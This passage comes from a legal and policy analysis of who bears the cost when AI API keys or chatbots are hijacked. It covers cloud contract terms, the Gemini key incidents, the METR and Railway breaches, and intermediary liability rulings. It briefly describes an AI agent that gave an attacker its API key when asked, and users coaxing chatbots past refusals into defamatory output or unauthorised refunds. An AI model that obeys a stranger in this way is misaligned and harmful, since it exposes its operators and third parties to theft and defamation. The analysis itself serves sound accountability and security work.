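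A carrier that cancelled a fraudulent bill still owed other companies for the calls. An AI provider that cancels one mostly loses the cost of its computing if it runs its own model, but if it resells another company's model, it may owe that company for every token. Mark Palchick, a telecoms lawyer, says in TransNexus' guide that many carriers will settle for their wholesale costs. An AI provider could similarly charge only for computing, and could probably afford to do so more often than carriers. It is also free to reduce its charges, while American carriers had to charge the prices in their tariffs.

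Toll fraud can be reduced by cutting off the criminal's income from payments between carriers, a remedy that AI lacks. In 2019 the FCC shifted certain connection charges onto local carriers that attracted inflated traffic. The scheme became less profitable but did not stop. TransNexus' *Domestic telecom toll fraud is still a problem* describes a later attack of 1,662 calls in 24 hours, mostly to Iowa. A freeloader who uses a chatbot to write code receives no such payment. But few people will run a script all night to collect answers they can't use or sell, so the largest AI bills are more likely to come from resale or from attackers who want to hurt the deployer.

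Telephone customers also suffered mainly from the bill. None of these decisions involved a stranger reading a third party's private messages, so they offer little guidance on cases like the Instagram takeovers.

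## What cloud contracts say and how disputed AI bills were settled

American telephone carriers had to publish their terms in a tariff, and customers could ask the FCC to strike down an unreasonable one. AI providers write their own contracts without a regulator's approval, so a customer whose account is hijacked initially owes the whole bill and has to ask for a refund, which the provider can usually refuse.

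### The standard terms

The table summarises the standard business terms that five large providers published in 2025. The companies revise their wording often, and large customers can negotiate their own terms.

| Provider | Who pays for unauthorised use | Who must police end users | Who indemnifies whom | Limit on the provider's liability | When the provider may suspend service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
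| Amazon | Customer, unless Amazon's own breach of contract caused it | Customer, which must cut off users it knows are breaking the rules | Customer covers claims over its own and its users' use; Amazon covers intellectual property claims | Fees for the service over the previous 12 months | Security risk, possible fraud, breach or late payment |
| Google | Customer, for any use of its account | Customer, which must make reasonable efforts to stop unauthorised use | Customer covers claims over its own materials and forbidden uses; Google covers intellectual property claims | Fees over the previous 12 months | At once if it suspects unauthorised access; usually after 24 hours for breaches of its use policy |
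| Microsoft | Customer, which must keep its credentials secret | Customer, which controls access | Customer covers claims that its use broke the law or harmed someone; Microsoft covers intellectual property claims | Fees for the product over the previous 12 months | Serious breach, with notice unless the matter is urgent |
| OpenAI | Customer, for activity under its account | Customer | Customer covers claims over its application and forbidden uses; OpenAI covers intellectual property claims | Fees over the previous 12 months | Breach or security risk |
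| Anthropic | Customer, for activity under its account | Customer | Customer covers claims over its products and forbidden uses; Anthropic covers intellectual property claims | Fees over the previous 12 months | Attack on the service, forbidden use or legal prohibition |

The indemnities give little protection to a deployer whose application is hijacked. A provider will defend a shop if an author sues because the model copied a book, but not if someone sues because the shop's assistant gave their address to a stranger. If that person also sues the provider, the shop may have to pay for the provider's defence.

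The liability limit also favours the provider. If the provider were at fault, a firm that spends $180 a month could recover at most roughly a year's payments, or $2,160, in damages, but there is no limit on what the firm owes for usage.

All five providers' terms allow them to suspend a suspicious account but do not require it. A provider that sees a customer's usage rise a hundredfold and does nothing has probably not breached its contract. Providers have some reason to hesitate, since a mistaken suspension can be expensive for the customer. On 19 May 2026, Google Cloud's automated systems wrongly suspended the account of Railway, a company that hosts other companies' applications. Google restored access within nine minutes, but Railway's service was down for about eight hours, according to Random Chaos' *Railway Hit by 8-Hour Outage*.

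### The shared responsibility model

Cloud companies justify these terms with the shared responsibility model, which divides security work between provider and customer. The provider protects the buildings, the machines and the software that runs them, while the customer protects its passwords, chooses its settings and secures whatever it builds. Amazon calls these two parts "security of the cloud" and "security in the cloud". A leaked key or a support chat without a login is the customer's responsibility.

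The division makes sense for most security work, because Amazon can't know which of a customer's employees should have a password. But it assigns tasks without settling who should bear the losses. One can agree that a shop should guard its key and still think the provider should absorb most of a $36,000 bill when the shop fails to. AT&T's caps on toll fraud worked that way.

Prompt injection fits the shared responsibility model poorly. The provider trains the AI model to follow the shop's instructions, while the shop decides what tools the AI can use, so a hijacked refund involves both. Microsoft has published a version of the shared responsibility model for AI that separates the model platform, the application and the way people use it. Microsoft takes on more of the work when it sells a more complete product. This helps to assign tasks, but an attack can still succeed because of weaknesses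 on both sides.

The customer also has to know where the provider's part ends. In 2026 many of Google's customers discovered that this boundary had moved.

### Google's Gemini bills

On 11 and 12 February 2026, someone used a Google Cloud key belonging to a software company in Mexico to generate text and images with Gemini, Google's AI model. The company had three developers and usually spent $180 a month. *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* (Tom's Hardware) puts the bill at $82,314.44 for 48 hours, about 457 months of the company's usual spending.

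The Register, a technology news site, reported the case in March. Briefly published extracts from the coverage, in which the developer said that a Google representative had cited the shared responsibility model and said the developer's company had to pay. The developer feared that even a third of the bill would bankrupt the company. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) reported that Google had not reduced the bill by 5 March.

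Truffle Security, a company that looks for leaked credentials, had meanwhile found a wider problem. Google had told website owners to put keys for services such as Google Maps in the public code of their pages. This was fairly harmless while Google used the keys only to identify whom to bill for a map. But when anyone in the same Google Cloud project switched on Gemini, the old Maps key began to work for Gemini too, and Google sent no warning. New keys also worked by default for every service the project had enabled.

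CloudQuery, a software vendor, says that Truffle Security scanned millions of websites and found 2,863 exposed keys of this kind, some of them Google's own. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Google at first regarded the behaviour as intended. Google later told the site that it had worked with the researchers and introduced "proactive measures to detect and block leaked API keys".

It isn't clear whether the Mexican firm's key was one of these. The developers said only that someone had compromised it, and in February The Hacker News reported that nobody knew whether criminals had exploited the flaw. Truffle Security later listed the case among attacks that needed only a key copied from a public web page. The distinction matters because publishing a Gemini key was careless, but firms that published Maps keys were following Google's advice.

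Other customers gave clearer accounts, though only from their own side. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, a post on Google's developer forum, a man in Brazil wrote that his family's tyre shop website normally cost $44 a month. He had created a Maps key in 2021 and switched on Gemini in late 2025 for a small internal tool. On 10 June 2026, Google charged the shop's credit card $7,500 within an hour, with another $6,500 pending. Another customer, in *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation*, blamed the bill on a Maps key from 2018 and had waited over two months for a decision.

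Google's support staff seem to have started from the contract. In *Unexpected Gemini API Billing Spike*, a customer with a $6,909 bill quoted them as saying that usage was generally "valid usage" unless a direct error on Google's side had caused it, even if the customer had not intended it. The customer's key was used for more than a billion requests in about a month, and Google rejected 99% of them for coming too fast. So Google could already refuse requests in real time, which AT&T said it could not do in the early 1990s. But Google's controls limited only the speed of requests, not the size of the bill.

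Google also raised some customers' spending limits automatically as their usage grew. This helps a business whose product is becoming popular, but a thief's usage can also raise the limit that should contain the theft.

Google refunded some customers after the press covered their bills, but a customer's chance of a refund should not depend on finding a journalist. Some customers got relief after a long wait. In TokenLedger's *The incident* (2026), a founder says that Google waived a bill of roughly $48,000 in the fifth month, after he had drafted an email to future investors explaining his bankruptcy. He now sells software to prevent such bills, so he benefits from a frightening story, but his description of the delay matches other customers' accounts. By comparison, Britain's rule on bank transfers that people are tricked into making requires a refund within five business days.

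Google has a reason not to refund every claim, since a support agent can't easily tell theft from a customer's own overspending. But an old Maps key that suddenly makes thousands of image requests is better evidence of theft, and Google has that evidence.

Google then introduced a preview, or test version, of spending caps for Gemini. If the Mexican firm's charges built up evenly, they came to about $1,715 an hour, and a $500 cap that took ten minutes to act would have stopped the bill at roughly $786. But companies usually offer previews without their normal guarantees, so a customer whose cap fails may struggle to make the provider pay. By contrast, Ascom, the payphone owner, had paid for the call block that failed.

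On 19 June 2026, nine days after the tyre shop's charges, Google stopped accepting unrestricted keys for Gemini, citing "unauthorized usage and billing risks". According to Truffle Security, Google also planned to replace all standard keys with a new type of credential by September. Google Cloud's *Securing Your Gemini and Google API Keys* says that customers can no longer create entirely unrestricted keys in its console. Changing the default protected even customers who had never heard of the problem, which warnings to website owners could not have done.

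### A bill without a stolen key

One developer published an application that used Gemini. A stranger found its public address and sent requests to it, and Google sent the developer a large bill. Nobody had stolen a key; the application passed each request on with its own valid credential, as it was supposed to.

The June change would not have helped, because a key restricted to Gemini still works for Gemini. Leaked-key scanners would have found nothing either. Under the contract, this was ordinary use by an end user, whom the developer had to police.

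Freeloading on a support chat works the same way, so this is the Google case most relevant to a small shop. A login or a spending cap would have limited the bill. A provider that also supplies the publishing tool can help, because it decides whether new applications are open to everyone or require a login.

### METR, Railway and Mandiant's clients

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, did not have to pay for about $600,000 of usage that an attacker stole (METR, 2026). In March 2026 one of its researchers was running AI agents on a rented server that was supposed to require a Google login, but a fault in an AI-written program on the server silently turned off the login check. The attacker found the server, hijacked an agent by asking it for its API key, and then used the key for three weeks.

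The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so the developer bore the cost. The case supports the telephone carriers' argument that customers take less care when they don't pay. METR explained that without a bill it had no natural limit on its spending. It was also used to large volumes of requests and strange errors, so it overlooked the warning signs.

But the same case counts against the provider. METR had no way to put a spending limit on this type of key. The provider, which was giving away the computing and so had the most to lose, had not stopped the theft in three weeks either. METR has since added spending alerts where it can, but these don't cap spending.

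Railway's customers stored their AI keys on its platform so that their applications could use them, which was not careless. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) report in *Incident Report* that on 20 October 2026 an attacker exploited a previously unknown flaw in Railway's system for building applications, and the next day decrypted credentials from at most 1.85% of customer workspaces, or about 100,000. They believe the attacker was looking specifically for AI keys to sell. Antipov (2026) reports in *$740 тыс. за чужие ИИ-запросы* that the attacker searched Railway's key management service for two and a half hours, mainly choosing AI providers' secrets.

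Attackers used the stolen keys to run up about $740,000 in charges. Railway asked the AI providers for refunds and promised to cover whatever they refused (TechRadar, *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000*). The providers responded differently, and Railway published the refunds from each one (Maldonado, 2026, *Railway pagará 740.000 dólares por claves de IA robadas*). OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models through one account, declined to refund customers (iTnews, *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*). OpenRouter may itself have owed the model companies for the stolen usage.

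If Railway keeps its promise, the customers will pay nothing, and Railway will share the loss with the providers that gave refunds. A fault rule would produce a similar result, because the weakness was in Railway's systems and the customers could do little about it. On 21 October, Railway asked the providers to revoke the keys, as Cooper (2026) explained that evening in *Security Disclosure*. Customers could also cancel a key themselves, but they could not put a new one into their applications until Railway allowed updates again.

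The outcome depended on Railway's willingness and ability to pay. A similar breach at the Taiwanese host Zeabur also cost users money, and its founder promised compensation (OECD's *Zeabur Cloud Platform Breach Exposes AI Service API Keys, Causes User Losses* (2026)). Antipov reports that the security company Wiz compared incidents at nine or more platforms in October alone. A small host might go bankrupt before keeping such a promise, and its customers would again have to ask the AI providers for refunds.

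Mandiant, Google's breach-investigation unit, described the largest bills. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) covers incidents in finance, retail, technology and transport. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off access.

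*Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes a service that resold stolen access for about $60 a month and left a victim company with almost $1 million in costs. The resellers would need more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to collect $1 million, so seizing their income would probably not cover the loss. In another incident, attackers made over 500,000 requests in less than eight hours. One attacker kept replacing the accounts it used while watching the provider's billing page to see how much the victim was being charged.

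The victims received these bills. Neither Muncaster nor Sugue reports that a provider cancelled any of them, although a refund could have followed later. Mandiant recommends spending caps, limits for each model and keys that work only for the services they need. This advice is sound, but Mandiant's parent company sells cloud services under a contract that makes customers pay for unauthorised use, which gives Mandiant a reason to stress what customers can do. In several incidents, the attacker switched on AI services that the victim had never used. A provider could require a second proof of identity before a dormant account starts using expensive models.

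### The $82,314 bill under older rules

The rules once used to divide telephone fraud losses would have led to very different results for the Mexican firm. The table applies each rule to the firm's bill, rounded to the nearest dollar.

| Rule | Customer owes | Provider forgoes |
|---|---|---|
| Full liability | $82,314 | $0 |
| AT&T's default plan, provider notices first | $25,000 | $57,314 |
| AT&T's default plan, customer notices first | $12,500 or $25,000 | $69,814 or $57,314 |
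| AT&T's $2,000 plan, provider notices first | $2,000 | $80,314 |
| The $50 limit on stolen cards | $50 | $82,264 |
| Nothing owed after reasonable precautions | $0, or $82,314 if the customer was careless | $82,314, or $0 |

The third row has two answers because the FCC's 2001 order does not explain how AT&T's 50% discount combined with its cap. If AT&T applied the cap first, the customer would owe $12,500, half of the $25,000 cap. If it halved the bill first, the result would be $41,157, which the cap would reduce to $25,000. In that case, a customer whose bill had passed $50,000 would gain nothing by being the first to notice. The $2,000 plan has the same ambiguity, so its customer would owe either $1,000 or $2,000.

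AT&T's default cap of $25,000 would barely have saved the firm, whose developer said that paying a third of its bill, $27,438, would mean bankruptcy. A fixed cap that a hospital could easily afford can bankrupt a company with three employees.

A cap could instead depend on the customer's normal spending. If each customer owed no more for unauthorised use than ten times its average monthly bill, the Mexican firm would owe $1,800, while a company that normally spent $50,000 a month could owe $500,000. The customer would still have a reason to guard its key, and the provider would have a reason to act when usage passed the cap. New customers have no average, so they would need a fixed cap at first.

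Applying the $50 credit card limit on customer liability to AI bills would leave the customer with little reason to take care and the provider with almost no time to act. At $1,715 an hour, the thief would pass $50 in under two minutes, compared with about 70 minutes for $2,000 and more than 14 hours for $25,000. Few providers could investigate an account in two minutes, so they would have to raise prices, block more honest customers or refuse small ones. Paying the AI bill by credit card doesn't make the limit apply, because the thief used the API key and not the card.

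The last rule would lead to disputes over what counts as reasonable. A court might well excuse a website owner who published a Maps key as Google had advised, but it would be less sympathetic to a developer who posted a Gemini key in public code. Because the whole bill would depend on that one finding, both sides would have reason to spend heavily on lawyers.

The provider's real loss is smaller than the table suggests, because part of the amount it forgoes is profit. If the computing cost Google half of what it billed, or $41,157, the $25,000 cap would leave Google about $16,000 out of pocket. Google could afford that far more easily than the firm could afford the full bill.

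### Whether a business can challenge the terms as unfair

Consumer protection laws usually don't cover companies, but some countries let small businesses challenge unfair standard contracts. Google's terms are normally governed by California law. California courts can refuse to enforce an unconscionable term, meaning one that is unreasonably one-sided and that the customer had no real choice about. In *A & M Produce v. FMC* (1982), a California appeal court used this doctrine to protect a farming company that had bought an unsuitable machine for sorting tomatoes. The state's telephone regulator relied on it in 2010 to protect a flower shop from a bill for hacked calls.

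An AI customer would have a harder case than the flower shop, partly because the telephone regulator could decide whether charges were reasonable and no regulator has that power over AI prices. Rules that make account holders pay for what happens on their accounts are also common and have an obvious purpose. The customer's best argument would rely on the circumstances, for example that the provider had changed what an old key could do, offered no hard spending cap, and charged its full profit margin on the stolen usage. Google's decision to block unrestricted keys probably wouldn't prove it was at fault, because American courts generally don't treat a later repair as evidence of earlier carelessness.

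In Britain, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 lets courts review some standard terms between businesses. It could require the limit on a provider's liability to be reasonable. It is less likely to apply to the rule on unauthorised use, because that rule sets what the customer owes and does not excuse the provider from anything. The Act's main controls also don't apply when English law governs a contract only because the parties chose it.

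German courts can also review standard terms between businesses, and tend to reject those that make one side liable regardless of fault. A provider would answer that it is charging for a service, not claiming damages. The EU's Data Act bans some unfair terms that one business imposes on another, but only terms about data.

Australian law probably gives small businesses the best chance of contesting charges for unauthorised use. It covers companies with fewer than 100 employees or less than A$10 million in annual turnover, and since November 2023 courts have been able to fine companies for using unfair terms in standard contracts. A term is unfair if it creates a significant imbalance between the parties, would harm the customer, and is not reasonably necessary to protect the other side's legitimate interests. Providers can argue that they need to charge for unauthorised use because otherwise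 customers would falsely claim to have been hijacked. That argument is good for charges from the first few hours of a theft, but much weaker for charges that build up after the provider has noticed a problem.

A customer should raise these arguments before it pays. The limit on the provider's liability restricts what the customer can claim in damages, but it doesn't normally stop the customer from arguing that it never owed the money. Raising them early is little help to a business whose card has already been charged, as Google had done with the Brazilian tyre shop. Disputing the charge with the card company might recover the payment, but the provider could respond by closing the account.

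Since 2010 the European Union has dealt with a similar problem by requiring mobile operators to cut off data roaming at a default limit of about €50 a month, unless the customer agrees to spend more. A default limit of $500 would have stopped the Mexican firm's charges in less than 20 minutes, but the firm would have lost access to Gemini until someone raised the limit.

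## When the law holds an intermediary responsible for its users

A contract can settle whether a shop or its AI provider pays for stolen tokens, but it doesn't bind an outsider harmed by a hijacked chatbot. The outsider can sue under the general law, and the shop and the provider will probably both argue that the user caused the harm. Telephone companies, web hosts and social networks have made the same argument for decades. Lawyers call them intermediaries because they carry or host what other people say and do, and legislators and judges have developed several rules on when to accept the argument. These rules don't determine who pays the usage bill, which is a debt between the shop and the provider.

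### Four rules with different tests

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act (1996) gives intermediaries their broadest protection. A court may not treat an online service, or someone who uses one, as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". Anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information counts as its provider, so a company that helped to write a post can lose its immunity. The immunity does not apply to federal criminal prosecutions or intellectual property claims.

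A company keeps this immunity even after someone warns it about a harmful post. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a prankster posted Kenneth Zeran's telephone number on an AOL message board, in advertisements for T-shirts that mocked the Oklahoma City bombing. Zeran complained to AOL, but more posts appeared. A federal appeals court held that AOL was immune, because companies would have a reason to delete whatever anyone complained about if complaints could make them liable.

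Another appeals court limited this immunity in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). A flat-sharing website required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children. The site lost immunity for those answers because it had demanded them, but kept immunity for whatever users wrote in a blank comments box.

The US copyright safe harbour, which Congress created in 1998, depends on how a company behaves. A web host owes no damages for infringing files that its users store if it does not know about them, removes them promptly after a proper notice, and does not profit directly from infringement it could control. The host must also name an agent to receive notices and, in appropriate circumstances, close the accounts of repeat infringers. A company that only provides internet access has nothing to remove, but it must also act against repeat infringers.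 If a company falls outside the safe harbour, the copyright owner still has to prove a claim against it.

The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar exemption for hosts of all kinds of illegal content. A host is not liable for what a user stores if it does not know that the content is illegal, or if it acts quickly once it knows. In claims for damages, a host also counts as knowing if it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. A notice gives the host knowledge only if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. EU countries may not make hosts monitor everything, but their courts can order a host to stop a particular violation.

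Common-law aiding and abetting, by contrast, is a ground for liability. The leading American case is *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983). Linda Hamilton lived with a burglar and kept the accounts for the stolen goods. When he killed a householder, the court held her liable for damages, although she knew nothing of the killing. The claimant must show that someone committed a wrong, that the defendant was generally aware of playing a part in illegal activity, and that the defendant knowingly gave substantial help.

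### What Taamneh and Cox require beyond knowledge

On 1 January 2017 a gunman from the Islamic State killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. Relatives of Nawras Alassaf, one of the victims, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a US law that makes people liable for knowingly giving substantial assistance to terrorism. They argued that the companies had known for years that the group recruited on their services, had recommended its posts and had removed too few of them.

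In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that Twitter, Facebook and Google had aided and abetted the Islamic State's attack on the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in someone else's wrong. The companies' algorithms treated the group's posts like any others, and nothing tied the companies to the attack. Failing to remove users is not participation unless a separate duty requires removal. Thomas left room for liability when a company provides an ordinary service in an unusual way.

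The evidence of knowledge was much stronger in *Cox v. Sony*. Record companies sued Cox, an internet provider, in 2018 for ignoring more than 163,000 notices about subscribers illegally downloading music. According to Music Business Worldwide's *US Supreme Court sides with Cox Communications in landmark music piracy case*, they had evidence that a manager responsible for piracy complaints told staff to "F the DMCA", the copyright law that contains the safe harbour. A jury awarded them $1 billion in 2019. An appeals court set aside part of the verdict in 2024 and ordered a new trial on damages, but still held Cox liable for contributing to the infringement.

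The Supreme Court heard the case on 1 December 2025 and ruled for Cox on 25 March 2026. All nine justices agreed on the result (SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*). The majority held that a service provider is liable for a user's infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement" (Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*). The copyright owner can prove this intent by showing that the company either encouraged the infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Thomas, again writing for the Court, refused to hold Cox liable "merely for failing to terminate Internet service to infringing accounts" (Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026)).

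AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) reports that Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have kept other grounds of liability. The majority's test also weakens the safe harbour, because a company that would not be liable anyway has little reason to meet the safe harbour's conditions, such as closing the accounts of repeat infringers.

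By this reasoning, a model provider does not become liable just because it knows that strangers hijack some of its customers' chatbots. The law firm Knobbe Martens expects the ruling to matter for generative AI (*The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability*). But *Cox* is a copyright case, and Cox only carried files that other people had made, whereas a language model writes the text itself.

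### Whether a chatbot's words belong to the user or the company

Section 230 protection depends on who supplied the information, so a company that relies on it after a hijack has to argue that the user did. Justice Neil Gorsuch doubted that this argument would work for generative AI during the hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, the companion case to *Taamneh*. His remark is not binding, and the Court decided *Gonzalez* without ruling on Section 230.

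Peter Henderson, a computer scientist and lawyer, thought immunity would depend on a system's design. In *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023), an article for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Henderson wrote that a system could keep a plausible claim to immunity by piecing together other people's content, as Google does in the short extracts under its search results. The more a company shapes a model's answers to its own preferences, the weaker that claim becomes. Henderson noted the awkward result that the law might reward companies for doing less safety training.

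A German court has since considered a product close to Henderson's example, the AI summaries that Google now puts above many search results. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ruled on 28 May that these summaries can be Google's own statements.

The case began when someone searched for a publishing house together with the German word for "scam", which Google's search box had suggested. The summary opened with "Yes", connected the publisher with dubious companies and advised readers what to do. None of the linked pages made that connection, and the first one listed did not mention the publisher.

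Google argued that it only displayed other people's information, so it should be liable only after notice of an obvious violation. The court disagreed for three main reasons. The summary used its own wording and structure, it contained claims that appeared in no source, and the publisher had nobody else to sue for those claims, because the owners of the linked websites had never made them.

German courts limit search engines' liability because the internet would be unusable without them, but the Munich court found that people could manage without Google's summaries. It also rejected the argument that users know they should check the links, applying the principle that newspapers are liable for a misleading front page even if the article inside corrects it. It therefore refused Google the hosting exemption in the Digital Services Act. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes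 It Legally Liable* (2026) reported on 12 June that the company would appeal. No appeal decision had surfaced by early December.

Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court decided for Google in a dispute with a perfume company, which had objected to AI answers that listed cheap imitations of its scents. LG Berlin II (2026) held that Google was not using the trademarks itself, because it did not steer the content and only provided the technical means of presenting material from other websites. Two differences help reconcile the decisions. Trademark liability depends on whether a company uses a sign in its own commercial communication, which is a narrower question than whether it made a statement. The Berlin summaries also repeated comparisons that other websites had published, whereas the Munich summary contained a made-up connection. The Berlin court did not consider whether Google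 had ignored a warning, because the perfume company had expressly excluded that question.

Neither case involved a shop that uses somebody else's model, but on 12 May the higher regional court in Hamm ruled on a company's own chatbot. A cosmetic medical practice's chatbot had falsely told visitors that its two managing doctors were specialists in plastic surgery. The practice argued that the software worked autonomously and that a contractor had trained it only on accurate text. The court held the practice responsible, partly because it had easily stopped the false answers after a complaint by adding an instruction and a filter for the word "specialist". DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) discusses the ruling alongside *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which an airline had to pay for its chatbot's mistake. The Hamm decision is not final, because the court allowed an appeal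 to Germany's Federal Court of Justice (CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026)).

The people in these cases asked ordinary questions, while a hijacker tries to get the bad answer. The closest German authority on that difference is a copyright judgment against OpenAI, in which LG München I (2025) held that the operator of a language model is liable for infringing answers because it controls them. The court accepted that control can pass to a user who provokes the answer, but not through simple prompts. An appeal is pending.

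The distinction suggests a workable line between what the user dictated and what the model added. If a user types "Fix my spelling: the plumber stole my watch", the accusation comes from the user. If the user asks for "something damning about the plumber" and the model invents a criminal conviction, the accusation comes from the company's software. The case of a user who spends forty messages getting past a chatbot's refusals falls somewhere in between.

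### A false accusation a week after a warning

Suppose a user asks a furniture shop's chatbot for something damning about a local plumber, and the chatbot falsely says the plumber was convicted of stealing from customers. The user posts the answer on a social network with the shop's logo above it, and the plumber loses $20,000 of work. A week earlier, the plumber had told the shop that its chatbot was writing such things, but the shop had done nothing, and nobody had told the model provider.

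| Rule | Model provider | Shop | What the warning changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 230 | Probably not immune, because its model invented the conviction | Probably not immune either, though it can argue that the provider or the user supplied the text | Nothing |
| Copyright safe harbour | Irrelevant, because a false accusation is not copyright infringement | Irrelevant | Nothing |
| EU hosting exemption | Probably unavailable, because the model wrote the text | Probably unavailable for the same reason | The shop would lose the exemption even if it had applied |
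| Aiding and abetting | Not liable, because it knew nothing | Probably not liable, because it did not take part | It proves knowledge but not participation |

Even without immunity, the shop is not automatically liable. Under American defamation law, the plumber must show that the shop passed a false statement to somebody else, was at least careless in doing so, and caused harm. The chatbot wrote only to the user, who had asked for an attack and had little reason to believe it, and the harm came from the post. But a publisher can be liable for repetition it could have foreseen, and the warning makes it much harder for the shop to argue that the post was unforeseeable. The plumber has no such evidence against the provider.

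A defamation claim can fail if only the user saw the statement and did not believe it. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT told a journalist that a radio host, Mark Walters, had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had not believed it. The plumber has a better case because people who saw the post may have believed the accusation.

In Germany, the plumber could seek an injunction without proving carelessness. The shop would argue that the statement was not its own because the user provoked the answer. Even if that were true, the shop could lose if it had ignored a warning, because German law also holds an intermediary responsible for ignoring notice of an obvious violation. Much would depend on what the plumber sent, since an official certificate showing no convictions would make the violation obvious, while a bare complaint might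 not.

The provider's position is less certain. The Munich court held Google responsible because Google both offered the AI to the public and controlled its algorithms. But in the plumber's case, the shop offers the chatbot and the provider controls the model. Unless it has been warned, the provider has a good argument that it is only an indirect participant.

The shop would come closer to aiding and abetting if it responded to the warning by advertising its chatbot as a way to embarrass neighbours, because it would then be encouraging misuse, which Cox never did with its subscribers.

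If the chatbot had written out a song's lyrics instead, the safe harbour would become relevant. But it covers material that a host stores at a user's direction, and these lyrics came from the model. *Cox* would probably protect both companies from liability for the user's post, despite the warning, because neither intended the infringement. *Cox* would not protect them from a claim that they had made the copy themselves.

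The plumber's quickest remedy is probably against the social network that carries the post. In the EU, the network would have to act on a proper notice or risk losing its exemption from liability. In the United States, Section 230 would probably protect the network even if it left the post up.

### A duty that begins with notice

The most useful part of these rules to borrow is the duty to act on notice, because deployers cannot foresee every trick but can respond to reported ones. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a German law firm's analysis, argues against treating every AI answer as the company's own statement but accepts that a company should check an answer after a complaint. The Munich court left open whether the duty to check begins only with a complaint, because the publisher had complained. It held that the duty is not limited to obvious violations, since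 Google could compare its summary with the linked pages without contacting anyone.

That dispute also shows why the duty needs a working address for complaints. The publisher's lawyer emailed Google on 2 February 2026, and Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so the lawyer used its online form. On 10 February a search still produced a similar summary, and on 24 February Google asked for more information, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. American copyright law avoids some of this difficulty by making hosts name an agent to receive notices. A shop could put a "report this answer" button in the chat window and send each report to its vendor and provider, which can look for the same trick on other sites.

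The time limit should depend on what the chatbot can do. An assistant that opens accounts or pays refunds should lose that power within a day or two of a credible report, while a shop could take longer to check a disputed statement by its chatbot. The Instagram takeovers lasted 44 days and affected up to 20,225 people. If someone had reported the trick on the tenth day and Meta had been given two days to respond, a notice rule would have made Meta responsible for up to about 14,700 of those cases, assuming the takeovers were evenly spread.

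A notice duty alone would leave out the other 5,500 or so victims, including the first. It should therefore add to ordinary negligence, not replace it, since nobody needs a warning to know that a password tool should check who owns an account.

False reports are another problem. A shop could send dozens of invented complaints to get a rival's chatbot switched off before Christmas. The law should therefore require whoever receives a report to investigate it rather than comply automatically, and anyone who knowingly sends a false report should pay for the damage, as American copyright law already provides.

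Removal is harder to apply to chatbots than to hosted posts, because a chatbot writes each answer afresh and deleting one does not prevent the next. In Munich, Google said that an update had removed the disputed text, but the court still granted the injunction because the claims could return. A filter can block a single word, as the medical practice's did, but a filter for the plumber's name would also stop the plumber from using the chat to buy a chair.

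The rule on repeat infringers is no easier to apply, because it assumes that the company knows who its users are. Cox could identify subscribers by their accounts, but a company running a support chat without a login sees only an internet address, which a hijacker can change in seconds.

Intermediary rules offer companies the least protection when a chatbot takes actions. Section 230 and the hosting exemption protect companies from liability for other people's information, and a password reset or a refund is not information that a user has published. Henderson's analysis expressly assumed that models do not act on their own. If a hijacked assistant empties an outsider's account, ordinary negligence law would probably apply to the shop and the provider.

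### Immunity for model providers

The case for immunity is that a provider handles millions of requests for thousands of applications and cannot check whether each person its model describes as convicted really was. If every complaint could lead to a lawsuit, the cheapest response would be to train the model to avoid writing about real people, which would also prevent honest uses such as biographies and reference letters. *Zeran* relied on this reasoning, and Grünecker makes a similar point about AI summaries. The injured person can still sue the user and the deployer.

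American providers can also invoke free speech. Henderson, Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley have argued that the First Amendment probably protects much of what a model writes, partly because users have a right to receive it. Courts have not settled the question. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida case about a teenager's suicide, the judge was not prepared at an early stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech.

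Immunity for the model provider can leave the victim uncompensated, because the user is often untraceable and the deployer may be poor. If the furniture shop has $5,000 and the provider is immune, the plumber bears $15,000 of the $20,000 loss. Congress gave websites immunity for words that other people had written, whereas a model provider trains the software that does the writing. If the provider stayed immune even after being warned, as websites do under Section 230, it would also lose its reason to block a trick that hundreds of deployers had reported. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed to exclude generative AI from Section 230, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked an attempt to pass their bill without a full vote.

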